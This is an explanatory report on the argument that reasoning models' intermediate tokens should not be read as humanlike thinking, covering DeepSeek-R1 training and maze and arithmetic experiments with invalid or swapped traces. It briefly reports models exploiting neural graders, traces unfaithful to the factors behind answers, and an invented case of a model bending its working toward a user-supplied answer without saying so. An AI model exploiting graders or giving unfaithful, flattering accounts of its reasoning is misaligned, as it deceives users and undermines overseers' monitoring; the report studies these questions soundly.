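# The argument against reading intermediate tokens as humanlike thinking

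## How reasoning models come to write text before their answers

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to produce a long stretch of text before it answers. When asked to solve an equation, it may generate several pages of algebra, false starts and remarks such as "wait" before it states a result. This text is usually called "chain of thought", "reasoning" or "thinking". In April 2025 a group led by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University objected to those names, and a revised version of the objection appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. That version, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), argues that the names imply a resemblance to the steps a person would take, that little concrete evidence supports the resemblance, and that the names give users false confidence and may lead researchers into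 fruitless work.

*Intermediate tokens* is the neutral term for the unedited text a model generates after the question and before its final answer. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, usually words or pieces of words. A *trace* is one complete sequence of intermediate tokens for a problem.

### Next-token generation, base models and fine-tuning

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each token of an answer therefore depends on all the text before it, including text the model has generated, so intermediate tokens can affect the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this and regard the gain in performance from intermediate tokens as beyond dispute, but they reject humanlike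 thinking as the explanation for it.

Development starts with pretraining. Developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text. The result is a *base model*, which has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, built its best-known reasoning models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a paper in Nature, the company's researchers acknowledge that this material contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked solutions. Some of the web pages also included answers generated by OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such material can already continue a problem with text that looks like a solution.

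Developers can then fine-tune the base model on examples that each contain a problem, a trace and an answer. They use the same next-token method to train the model to reproduce the trace and answer when given the problem. The traces may come from paid annotators, the logs of a search algorithm, or another language model. Developers usually filter traces from another language model, often by keeping every trace that ends in a correct answer without examining the steps. Because the model learns to imitate the examples, its traces take on their style, whether or not the examples are sound.

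### One problem through one training step

*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* uses no example traces. Developers reward the model for a correct final answer and do not score the content of the trace. Researchers call the method *zero-RL* when developers apply it directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example traces. DeepSeek used zero-RL to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report from January 2025, describes the procedure, and the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail.

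A problem that appears in both publications illustrates the procedure: for *a* > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*? The correct answer is (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. The obvious method is to square both sides twice, which gives a fourth-degree equation. Only one of its four roots satisfies the original equation. Since the four roots add up to zero, a solver who forgets to discard the other three will answer 0.

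The model generates 16 runs on this problem, each consisting of a trace and an answer. The runs differ because the software picks tokens with some randomness. A program then compares each final answer with the reference answer and assigns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Runs that place the trace between the required markers get a second reward of equal weight. The procedure does not check the algebra in the trace. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is difficult to determine. It also chose not to have a neural network grade the answers or the steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit the flaws of such graders.

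The next stage turns the 16 rewards into a signal for training. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each run with the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of run *i*, and *A*ᵢ, its "advantage", measures how much better or worse that run did than the group. Suppose all 16 runs respect the format and 4 of them reach the right answer. The mean accuracy reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed run about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful runs more probable and the failed ones less so. Two further terms restrain the adjustment. One limits how much a change in a run's probability can count, and the other penalises drift from a reference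 copy of the model. If all 16 runs instead succeed, or all fail, their rewards are equal and the algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them.

Training assigns a single advantage to the whole run. A trace that contains an algebra mistake but still ends in the right expression therefore becomes more probable, including the mistake, while a careful trace with a copying error in its last line becomes less probable. Over many problems, sound steps should lead to correct answers more often than unsound ones, so training has some indirect influence on the steps. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that influence is. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 512 runs.

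### From "chain of thought" to "thinking"

The terms "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" are older than this kind of training. In 2021, Nye and colleagues used "scratchpad" for intermediate computation in language models. "Chain of thought" became a common name for a prompting method in 2022, through papers by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues. A user either put a few worked examples into the prompt or added an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and the model then tended to produce intermediate steps. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the chain was at first advice that the user wrote by hand and the model appeared to follow.

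With reasoning models, the phrase "chain of thought" came to refer to text that a model is trained to generate without being prompted for it. OpenAI's o1 series was the first to improve results by lengthening this text, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, which still uses the phrase "Chain-of-Thought reasoning process". The caption to the report's graph of average response length during training says that the model learns to solve tasks "with more thinking time". The training set-up used the same word. Every problem was given to R1-Zero in a template stating that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" before it answers, and the tags around the trace were labelled "think". DeepSeek explains that it limited the template to structure, with no instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, so that it could observe how the model developed. This is a fair account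 of what the template required, but the template described the text as thinking before training began, so that description can't count as something the training revealed.

### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January report. The Nature version gives the final accuracy as 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised the figure to 86.7%. Meanwhile, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

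A passage from an intermediate version of the model, working on the equation above, caught readers' attention. The model squares both sides twice and arrives at the fourth-degree equation. It then produces the text "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," followed by a sentence about re-evaluating step by step. It writes out the original equation again and starts once more by squaring both sides. The printed excerpt ends there, before any answer, so it doesn't show whether the second attempt went better.

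*DeepSeek-R1* says that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone" and to spend more time thinking about a problem by re-evaluating its initial approach. The paper claims that reflection and the exploration of alternatives arose spontaneously, without being programmed, and made the model markedly better at hard problems. It presents the episode as a sign that reinforcement learning could "unlock new levels of intelligence in artificial systems".

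Guo and colleagues also counted words associated with reflection. This report uses *reflective phrase* for wording such as "wait", "aha" or "let me check", which in a person would suggest reconsidering. Three experts drew up a list of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the researchers found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These figures show that the wording changed, but they measure reflection only loosely, because the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in all kinds of text, and because the responses were growing longer, which by itself would raise a raw count. The timing of the spike also calls for some caution, because at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a run from 32,768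 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both length and performance at that step to the change.

The Nature version uses less anthropomorphic language, a change the team made in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. "New levels of intelligence" became "higher levels of capabilities", and the "aha moment" is now described as a sudden increase in the use of "wait", which readers can check by counting. Guo and colleagues still use the phrase "thinking time" and hold that the moment marks a distinct change in the model's reasoning patterns. Later work casts doubt on the original reading. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found self-reflection in some base models before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that in nearly half of the cases it compared, R1-Zero's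 responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to how training distributes reward.

DeepSeek-R1, the model the public came to know, was trained differently from R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1's base model on thousands of example traces. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's output in a natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more in that style. During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek also rewarded traces that kept to one language, which slightly reduced performance, so R1's training did score one feature of the trace. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". In the supplement to the Nature paper, the researchers attribute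 this mainly to product design, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. They add that such patterns may elicit unwarranted trust, and that R1's vivid style primarily reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than humanlike intelligence acquired by the model. The developers and their critics therefore hold similar views of R1's style, but R1-Zero is a harder case because nobody wrote example traces for it.

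### Raw traces, summaries and tool calls

Most people who use reasoning models never see a raw trace. DeepSeek-R1 displays its intermediate tokens in full, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold theirs on proprietary grounds while charging customers for them. Users of those products may instead see a summary, which is a separate text about the trace. A summary can be clear even when the trace is muddled, and it can omit the step that determined the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues, whose argument concerns only the raw traces, compare such summaries to the explanations people give after the fact, which serve to teach or persuade and may reveal little about how the person reached the conclusion.

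It also leaves out tool calls. Before it finishes, a model working as an agent may send a query to a search engine or a command to another program, and the result is added to the text it is working from. Researchers often call all of this text a "thinking trace". But a tool call has a meaning outside the model, whatever one concludes about the tokens around it. The program that receives the call must be able to process it, and its effects may be impossible to undo.

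Asking whether the raw trace "is reasoning" can mean several different things. A trace for the equation above might be easy to follow but contain a false step, or be correct in every line but have no influence on the answer. The terms below distinguish such cases.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trace validity | Whether each step of a trace is correct for the given problem and the steps lead to the answer |
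| Causal role | Whether changing or removing part of a trace changes the answer the model gives |
| Faithfulness | Whether a trace truly reports the factors and computations that produced the answer |
| Legibility | Whether a person can read and follow a trace, whatever its validity or faithfulness |
| Monitorability | How well a reader or an automated monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its trace |
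| Swapped trace | A trace from a different problem, paired in training with this problem's correct answer |
| Out-of-distribution problem | A test problem of a kind that differs from those in the model's training |

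## What the critique claims and what it does not claim

Kambhampati and colleagues criticize calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" on four grounds. They consider the label wishful, see little concrete evidence for it, hold that it creates false confidence, and suspect that it is drawing researchers into fruitless projects. On the web page for *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), they write that the label reflects a desire for language models to reason like people. That desire might explain why the label caught on, but people sometimes want to believe things that are true, so the criticism that it is wishful matters only if the evidence is lacking. The claim about false confidence concerns readers, so only studies of readers can support it. The group is more cautious about the effect on research,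 writing that the label "may be pushing the community" in the wrong direction.

The critics blame the "thinking" label for four research habits, one of which is trying to make traces readable. Their example is DeepSeek's work to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero, which they say lowered accuracy with no measured gain in trace validity. DeepSeek reported only a slight loss from its language reward. A company may want readable traces because its customers like them, so the example doesn't show that anyone at DeepSeek mistook the text for thought.

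Another habit is to assume that a correct or readable trace goes with a correct answer, or even produces it. The group sees evidence of how common this assumption is in the surprise at a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The study found that the answers of reasoning models are not always faithful to their traces. Researchers have also treated the length of a trace as a measure of effort. Some celebrated longer traces as a sign that a model was learning to reason, and others later celebrated shorter ones as a sign that it was learning to do so efficiently.

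The remaining habit is to suppose that a model has learned an algorithm because it imitates the algorithm's logs. Lehnert and colleagues trained a model called Searchformer on the search logs of A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and it came to produce shorter logs than A\* itself. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, its developers took this to mean that it had become "more optimal" than A\*. Taken literally, the claim is questionable, since A\* is provably optimal. A shorter log means a shorter search only if the model performed the search that the log describes, which the critics doubt.

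### The argument in steps

The paper doesn't number its premises. One reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Names such as "reasoning trace" lead people to read intermediate tokens as an account of how the model reached its answer, and to judge the answer by that account.
2. Training gives no assurance that the account is right, because developers often reward or select traces for their final answers alone.
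3. Models learn from human writing, so their traces would look like human working whether or not the models did anything similar to what people do.
4. Where a program can check the traces, valid traces and correct answers have come apart. With maze problems, for example, Valmeekam et al. (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy without improving trace validity.
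5. Other supposed signs of thinking, such as the word "aha" and the growing length of traces, have more ordinary explanations.
6. A plausible trace makes people trust an answer more, even when the answer is wrong.

The conclusion is that people should not treat the readable meaning of a trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer or of whether the answer is right. They should decide whether to trust an answer by checking the solution itself, and researchers should give the tokens a neutral name.

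The premise about training establishes only that developers don't enforce trace validity. Training may still favour sound steps indirectly, so the argument depends heavily on experiments with checkable traces. These experiments need formally structured problems, since programs can rarely check ordinary prose, and a result from mazes may not carry over to a large model writing about law or medicine.

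Traces may also be useful as evidence even without a guarantee that they are accurate. People rely on witnesses and weather forecasts because they have some idea how often these are wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on traces in the same way needs to know how often they mislead for a particular model and kind of task. Kambhampati and colleagues put the burden of proof on that person. They think it unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to computations inside the model.

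Renaming a fluent trace "intermediate tokens", as the group advises, might do little to reduce the false confidence it creates. The group illustrates false confidence with two imaginary friends, Tom and Mary, who each answer a question on a sheet of paper. Mary writes only an answer. Tom writes a different answer and fills the scratch area with plausible platitudes, and someone who doesn't know which answer is correct may well prefer his. That person would be persuaded by Tom's text even though nobody had called it reasoning. Researchers could test how much the name matters by showing people the same trace under different names.

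### What changed between 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS lists the 2025 version, by Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, under the same title. In its abstract, they object that names such as "thoughts" anthropomorphize "the model" and imply that its tokens resemble the steps a person might take. In the ICML abstract, Kambhampati and colleagues write instead of anthropomorphizing "the traces", which they say also implies that traces give the end user an interpretable window into the model's thinking.

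In the body of the ICML version, Kambhampati and colleagues further limit their reservations to "end user interpretability". They ask whether the prompt and the trace together lead to the solution in some logical way, beyond the fact that any added text changes the probabilities of later tokens. They state that their main argument is not about whether the tokens show humanlike reasoning, which they call "clearly hard to pin down". In the conclusion, they accept that intermediate tokens can have interpretable meaning and claim only that the tokens "don't necessarily have to have" it. When a trace makes sense, that may be a coincidence, due to similar rationales in the training data.

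Some readers of the 2025 version took it to make a stronger claim. The technology news site The Decoder summarised it as arguing that the tokens "lack any real semantic content or algorithmic meaning", and repeated the group's comparison with a "cargo cult", the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward forms of science. The ICML version no longer cites Feynman, but it still offers some support for the stronger reading. In a passage on the "aha moment", Kambhampati and colleagues, who use "derivational trace" as a neutral term for intermediate tokens, refer to "the false idea that derivational traces are semantically meaningful". Read literally, this means that traces have no meaning, but in the paper's conclusion the group claims only that they need not have any.

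The title, abstract and body therefore make different claims. The title is about resemblance to people, the abstract adds what users think they can learn from a trace, and the main argument is about logical validity. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on another. People make many mistakes when working through problems, so an invalid trace could still closely resemble human work, and a proof in machine notation can be valid without looking like anything a person would write. The group also cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work on how poorly people report their own mental processes, but that finding, if anything, makes an unreliable trace more humanlike.

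The critique's claims fit together best if users go wrong because traces look like human working. The resemblance leads them to assume that the steps are sound and that the model followed them. Experiments on validity then test part of that assumption, and the argument does not need to settle whether models "really think".

### Claims the paper does not make

The group doesn't regard traces as useless, and speculates that the tokens give the model a scaffold for fitting itself to solutions. It also accepts that reasoning models can solve hard problems, and the paper opens by crediting them with leading recent advances in planning and problem solving. Some confusion on this point is understandable, because in 2024 Kambhampati and others published a position paper whose title began "LLMs can't plan". That paper recommended pairing a language model with an outside verifier. Whether a model can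 solve a problem is a separate question from whether its trace explains its answer, and a user with a good verifier can check the answer without reading the trace.

Kambhampati and colleagues also exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself, and name the work of Bogdan and colleagues, who look for the parts of a trace that matter most to the final answer. A sympathetic blog post about the 2025 version, *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, makes much stronger claims. Its author suspects that it may be impossible in principle to look inside the cognitive processes of language models, and takes the paper to imply that nobody can rely on traces to audit a model's behaviour. The ICML paper contains a version of the point about auditing, but does not rule out studying a model from the inside.

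The exemption for tool calls affects which evidence counts. Ríos-García and colleagues argued in 2026 that "AI scientists", systems that carry out research tasks, reach results without being faithful to their reasoning traces. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that "reasoning traces" in that paper refers to tool calls and their results. The finding therefore concerns how an agent interacts with other programs and can't be used as evidence about intermediate tokens.

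The group is less careful on its web page than in the paper. On the web page, Kambhampati and colleagues note that models improve even when they learn from incorrect traces, and add that if traces were "doing the reasoning", this "should be impossible". But the result shows only that a model can improve without valid traces. A model trained differently, or the same model on harder problems, may still depend on the content of its trace. The web page also presents OpenAI's decision to hide o1's traces as an implicit admission that they are not interpretable. In the paper this is only a question in brackets. A company might equally hide a readable trace to stop competitors from training on it.

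### Five questions behind the word "thinking"

People who call a trace "thinking" may be referring to its legibility, validity, causal role, faithfulness, or resemblance to human thought. An invented example shows how a trace can have some of these five properties but lack others.

Suppose a user asks a model how many minutes pass between 14:50 and 17:20, and mentions that a colleague thinks the answer is 150. The model generates this trace: "From 14:50 to 16:50 is two hours, so 110 minutes. Hmm, then 16:50 to 17:20 is 40 minutes. 110 + 40 = 150." It answers 150, which is correct. Researchers then change "40" to "50" in the trace, and the model answers 160. In a separate test, they delete the colleague's opinion from the question, and the model writes 30 instead of 40 and answers 140.

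The trace is legible and sounds like a person working aloud. It is also invalid. Two hours are 120 minutes and the remaining interval is 30 minutes, so the answer is right only because the errors cancel. The trace has a causal role, since changing one number in it changed the answer. It is unfaithful because the colleague's opinion led the model to write 40, and the trace never mentions that opinion. Whether the process resembled human thought remains open. A person might also adjust a sum to agree with a colleague, but neither test compared the model with people.

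The table lists the main kinds of evidence and the question that each can answer.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of phrases such as "wait" or "aha" | Whether the text resembles human working | Whether anything changed inside the model |
| Comparison of people and models on the same problems | Whether their behaviour is similar | Whether similar processes produce it |
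| Readers' attempts to follow a trace | Legibility | Whether the steps are correct or affect the answer |
| A program that checks each step | Trace validity | Whether the model used the steps |
| Edits to a trace, or deletions from it | Causal role of that part | Whether the part works through its ordinary meaning |
| Hints added to the question | Some failures of faithfulness | Whether a trace that mentions the hint is otherwise complete |
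| Training on wrong or swapped traces | Whether a model needs valid traces to gain accuracy | How models with other training use their traces |
| Measurements of activity inside the model | Whether particular computations match the trace (faithfulness) | Whether the steps are correct |

An edit can show that a passage matters without showing that it matters because of its meaning. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones:

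$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program that computes the sixth number by this rule must first produce 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, which it uses to get 42. But the list doesn't contain the formula, so someone who saw only the list could not be sure how the program got from 14 to 42. Levy and colleagues then imagine a program that subtracts 10 from every number it reads and adds 10 to every number it writes. Its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program still works, but a reader who assumes that the written numbers are the ones it calculates with will be wrong about all of them.

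This shows that such behavior is possible, but language models may rarely behave that way. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that pretraining on so much human language may incline models to use words with their ordinary meanings. They still state without qualification that the tokens are not a faithful explanation, while the studies they cite support the weaker claim that traces are not reliably faithful.

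Trace validity is easier to measure, given suitable problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which Kambhampati co-wrote, uses synthetic school arithmetic problems in which the researchers know which quantities depend on which. A program checks that a trace defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from the right inputs, does the arithmetic correctly and ends at the requested quantity. A trace that uses the wrong input fails even if the number comes out right, as in one example where two quantities both equal 21. But the program doesn't check whether a step combines two quantities with the right operation, so a trace can pass and still lead to a wrong answer.

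Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On new problems within that range, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong inputs, an error that a casual reader could miss. The correct answers with invalid traces were about 18% of all answers at that level. Some of them may have been lucky, because a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

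Puduppully and colleagues call their conclusions "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter. They note that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, and that their experiments don't measure faithfulness. In the position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues use traces that fail logical checks as a reason to doubt that the tokens correspond to internal computations. They also need evidence from hints or from measurements inside the model to support that inference.

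## Training on wrong or mismatched traces

If reasoning models gain accuracy by learning sound steps from example traces, they should lose that gain when the traces are unsound. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical models on different traces and comparing their answers. The critique's main evidence is such an experiment by Valmeekam et al., who chose mazes because a program can check every line of a maze search.

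### A\* search and its validator

A\*, the method whose logs Searchformer imitated, finds a shortest path by keeping two lists of cells. The open list holds cells that the search has reached but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells it has finished with. Every cell *n* gets a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here *g*(*n*) is the number of moves from the start and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the moves still needed. In these experiments the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The search repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It ends when it closes the goal.

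Take an invented grid of three by three cells. The start is the bottom left cell (0,0), the goal is the bottom right cell (2,0), and a wall fills the cell between them. From the closing of the start onwards, the trace reads:

```
close 0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close 0 1 c1 c3
create 1 1 c2 c2
create 0 2 c2 c4
close 1 1 c2 c2
create 2 1 c3 c1
create 1 2 c3 c3
close 2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0
create 2 2 c4 c2
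close 2 0 c4 c0
```

"Create" means a cell joins the open list. The first two numbers are its coordinates, and the numbers marked "c" are *g* and *h*. The fourth and fifth lines add (1,1) with a score of 4 and (0,2) with a score of 6, so the search explores (1,1) next. The resulting path goes up, right, right and down.

The validator reads such lines in order and keeps its own open and closed lists. It accepts "create 1 1" because that cell is free and adjoins the cell just closed. It would reject "create 1 0" because that cell is a wall, and it would reject "close 1 2" as the third line because that cell isn't on the open list yet. It also rejects garbled lines, cells closed twice and traces that never close the goal. Finally, it works out which path the trace implies and compares it with the model's answer. A single error makes the whole trace invalid. The validator doesn't check whether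 the search was optimal, so a trace that explored (0,2) before (1,1) could apparently pass.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

Valmeekam et al. trained models with the design of a small Qwen2.5 language model but a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. The models had 380 million parameters and started from random values, so they had never seen any human writing. Each training example contained a 30 by 30 maze, an A\* trace and a shortest path. One training set had 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which never produces loops. Another had 500,000 with walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, as in Searchformer's training data. They tested the models on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators and counted any legal path to the goal as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

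After training on correct traces, the Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct answers came after a valid trace. The random-wall model solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and 81.1% of its correct answers came after a valid trace. Valmeekam et al. conclude that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct answer, because a reliable predictor would give 100%. That standard is very strict, and on Wilson mazes validity and correctness nearly coincide.

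The gap is wider on harder problems. In a separate run, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 mazes for which A\* needed between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. The model solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct answers followed valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2% and validity to 51.8%. Puduppully and colleagues found the same pattern with school arithmetic.

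These percentages give the share of correct answers that followed a valid trace, but someone reading a trace needs to know how often the answer agrees with a trace that looks sound. The error counts give some idea of this. Across all five test sets, 42.6% of the Wilson model's responses had no error. In another 8.2%, the trace broke no rule of the search, but the model's answer was a different path from the one the trace implied. So about one in six of its rule-abiding traces did not match the answer that followed.

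### Swapped traces

The researchers next trained models on swapped traces, which they made by randomly exchanging the A\* traces of different mazes. The table gives the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
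| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Kruskal's and the depth-first algorithm, like Wilson's, make mazes without loops, while Drunkard's Walk makes open, cave-like spaces. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and much better when trained on random-wall mazes. Retraining the random-wall models from different starting values gave a similar result, with the swapped-trace models scoring 86.8% on random-wall mazes and the correct-trace models 64.9%. Swapping the traces in a different random order also made little difference.

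In 59% of the swapped models' responses on the Wilson side, the first error was closing a cell that was never on the open list, usually because the trace began somewhere other than the start. In another 31%, it was exploring a wall. These errors indicate that the models had learned to write out a search of some other maze and then give the right path for the one in the question. That path can't be worked out from the trace, so the models can't have got it there.

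Each swapped trace is still a correct record of a search on a grid of the same size, so it shows which cells adjoin one another and how costs grow with distance. A randomly initialized model trained only on answers has to learn all this from the paths. That may explain part of the difference between 10.0% and 83.3% on Wilson mazes. The extra tokens also give a model more computation before it answers, and meaningless filler might do the same.

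For comparison, Valmeekam et al. tested a model that had already learned about grids and numbers. In an appendix, they describe fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* traces written as English sentences. On new Wilson mazes, the model scored 99.7% after training on answers only, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. In the same order, the scores were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3% on depth-first mazes, and 61.5%, 38.1% and 53.4% on Drunkard's Walk mazes. Training with swapped traces gave a higher score than answers alone on only one of the five kinds of maze, random walls, where the scores were 0.7% and 0.2%. Training with correct traces gave a higher score than swapped ones on all five.

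The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with their main ones, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the untuned model's 1.3% on Wilson mazes. But training on answers alone had the same effect, so the gain can't be attributed to the swapped traces. The researchers also suggest that Qwen may have met maze problems in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format. This could explain the high scores on Wilson mazes, but not why correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, where every correct answer followed a valid trace. The content of the training traces evidently mattered for the pretrained model.

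Swapping had a milder effect in the arithmetic experiments of Puduppully and colleagues, who also trained small models from scratch. Models trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly but never generated a valid trace. Models trained with 10% of the tokens scrambled in part of each trace nearly matched the accuracy of models trained on clean traces, even on problems harder than those in training. They also never generated a valid trace.

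### Mixtures of correct and swapped traces

With 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam et al. found that accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but training on a fully swapped set did at least as well as training on a fully correct one. Validity kept falling as the share of swapped traces rose. Accuracy should have fallen steadily too if only the quality of the examples mattered. The researchers infer that models need consistent traces more than correct ones, and Kambhampati and colleagues repeat the suggestion, with a "perhaps", in the position paper.

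The dip in accuracy could also mean that models trained on correct traces do use the traces' content. When all the training traces are correct, a model can learn to take its answer from the trace. When all are swapped, it can learn to work from the maze and ignore what the trace contains. With a mixture, neither method works every time, so accuracy falls. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. Altering the traces of the finished models and seeing which answers change would distinguish the two, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

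The dip may also matter in practice. Developers who keep every trace that ends in a correct answer will usually keep a mix of sound and unsound ones. If large models behaved like these small ones, training on that mix might be worse than training on only one kind, which would be a reason to check traces more carefully. However, an ordinary flawed trace differs a good deal from a swapped one because it is still about the right problem.

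### Reinforcement learning on the maze models

The maze models had so far learned by imitation, but the claims about "aha moments" concern models trained with rewards. Valmeekam et al. therefore trained their models further on 10,000 new mazes with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm DeepSeek used, with 16 runs per problem.

Accuracy rose in nearly every case, but trace validity did not always rise with it. The Wilson model trained on correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on its own kind of maze, and the share of its correct answers with valid traces rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The corresponding random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but that share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. It gave a correct answer after a valid trace on about 46% of mazes before reinforcement learning and about 39% afterwards, so most of its new correct answers came with invalid traces.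 The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy with no valid traces.

With a quarter of the traces in the training set swapped, reinforcement learning raised trace validity on Wilson mazes from 84.9% to 91.9%. With three quarters swapped, trace validity fell from 30.3% to 13.2%, while accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%.

This is strong evidence against assuming that outcome-based reinforcement learning repairs traces as a side effect, but weaker evidence that it generally damages them, because the Wilson model's traces held up. The reward depends only on the answer, and its effect on the steps seems to depend on how the model was already using them. These models also began reinforcement learning with a fixed style of trace copied from a search program, whereas R1-Zero had no example traces.

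### Wrong traces in question answering

Kambhampati's group then tried wrong traces with pretrained models and ordinary language. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about short texts. In one example, the text lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, and the question asks where else he worked while at Haigazian University. A correct trace names the type of question, here one about events "during" a period, and then quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers used a wrong question type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

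A small Llama model trained on incorrect traces learned to do this. It classified the question as "overlap", quoted a fact about a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and gave the museum as its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on three question sets. CoTemp covers events in time, MARCO contains real Bing search queries, and bAbI contains simple reading puzzles.

| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
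|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

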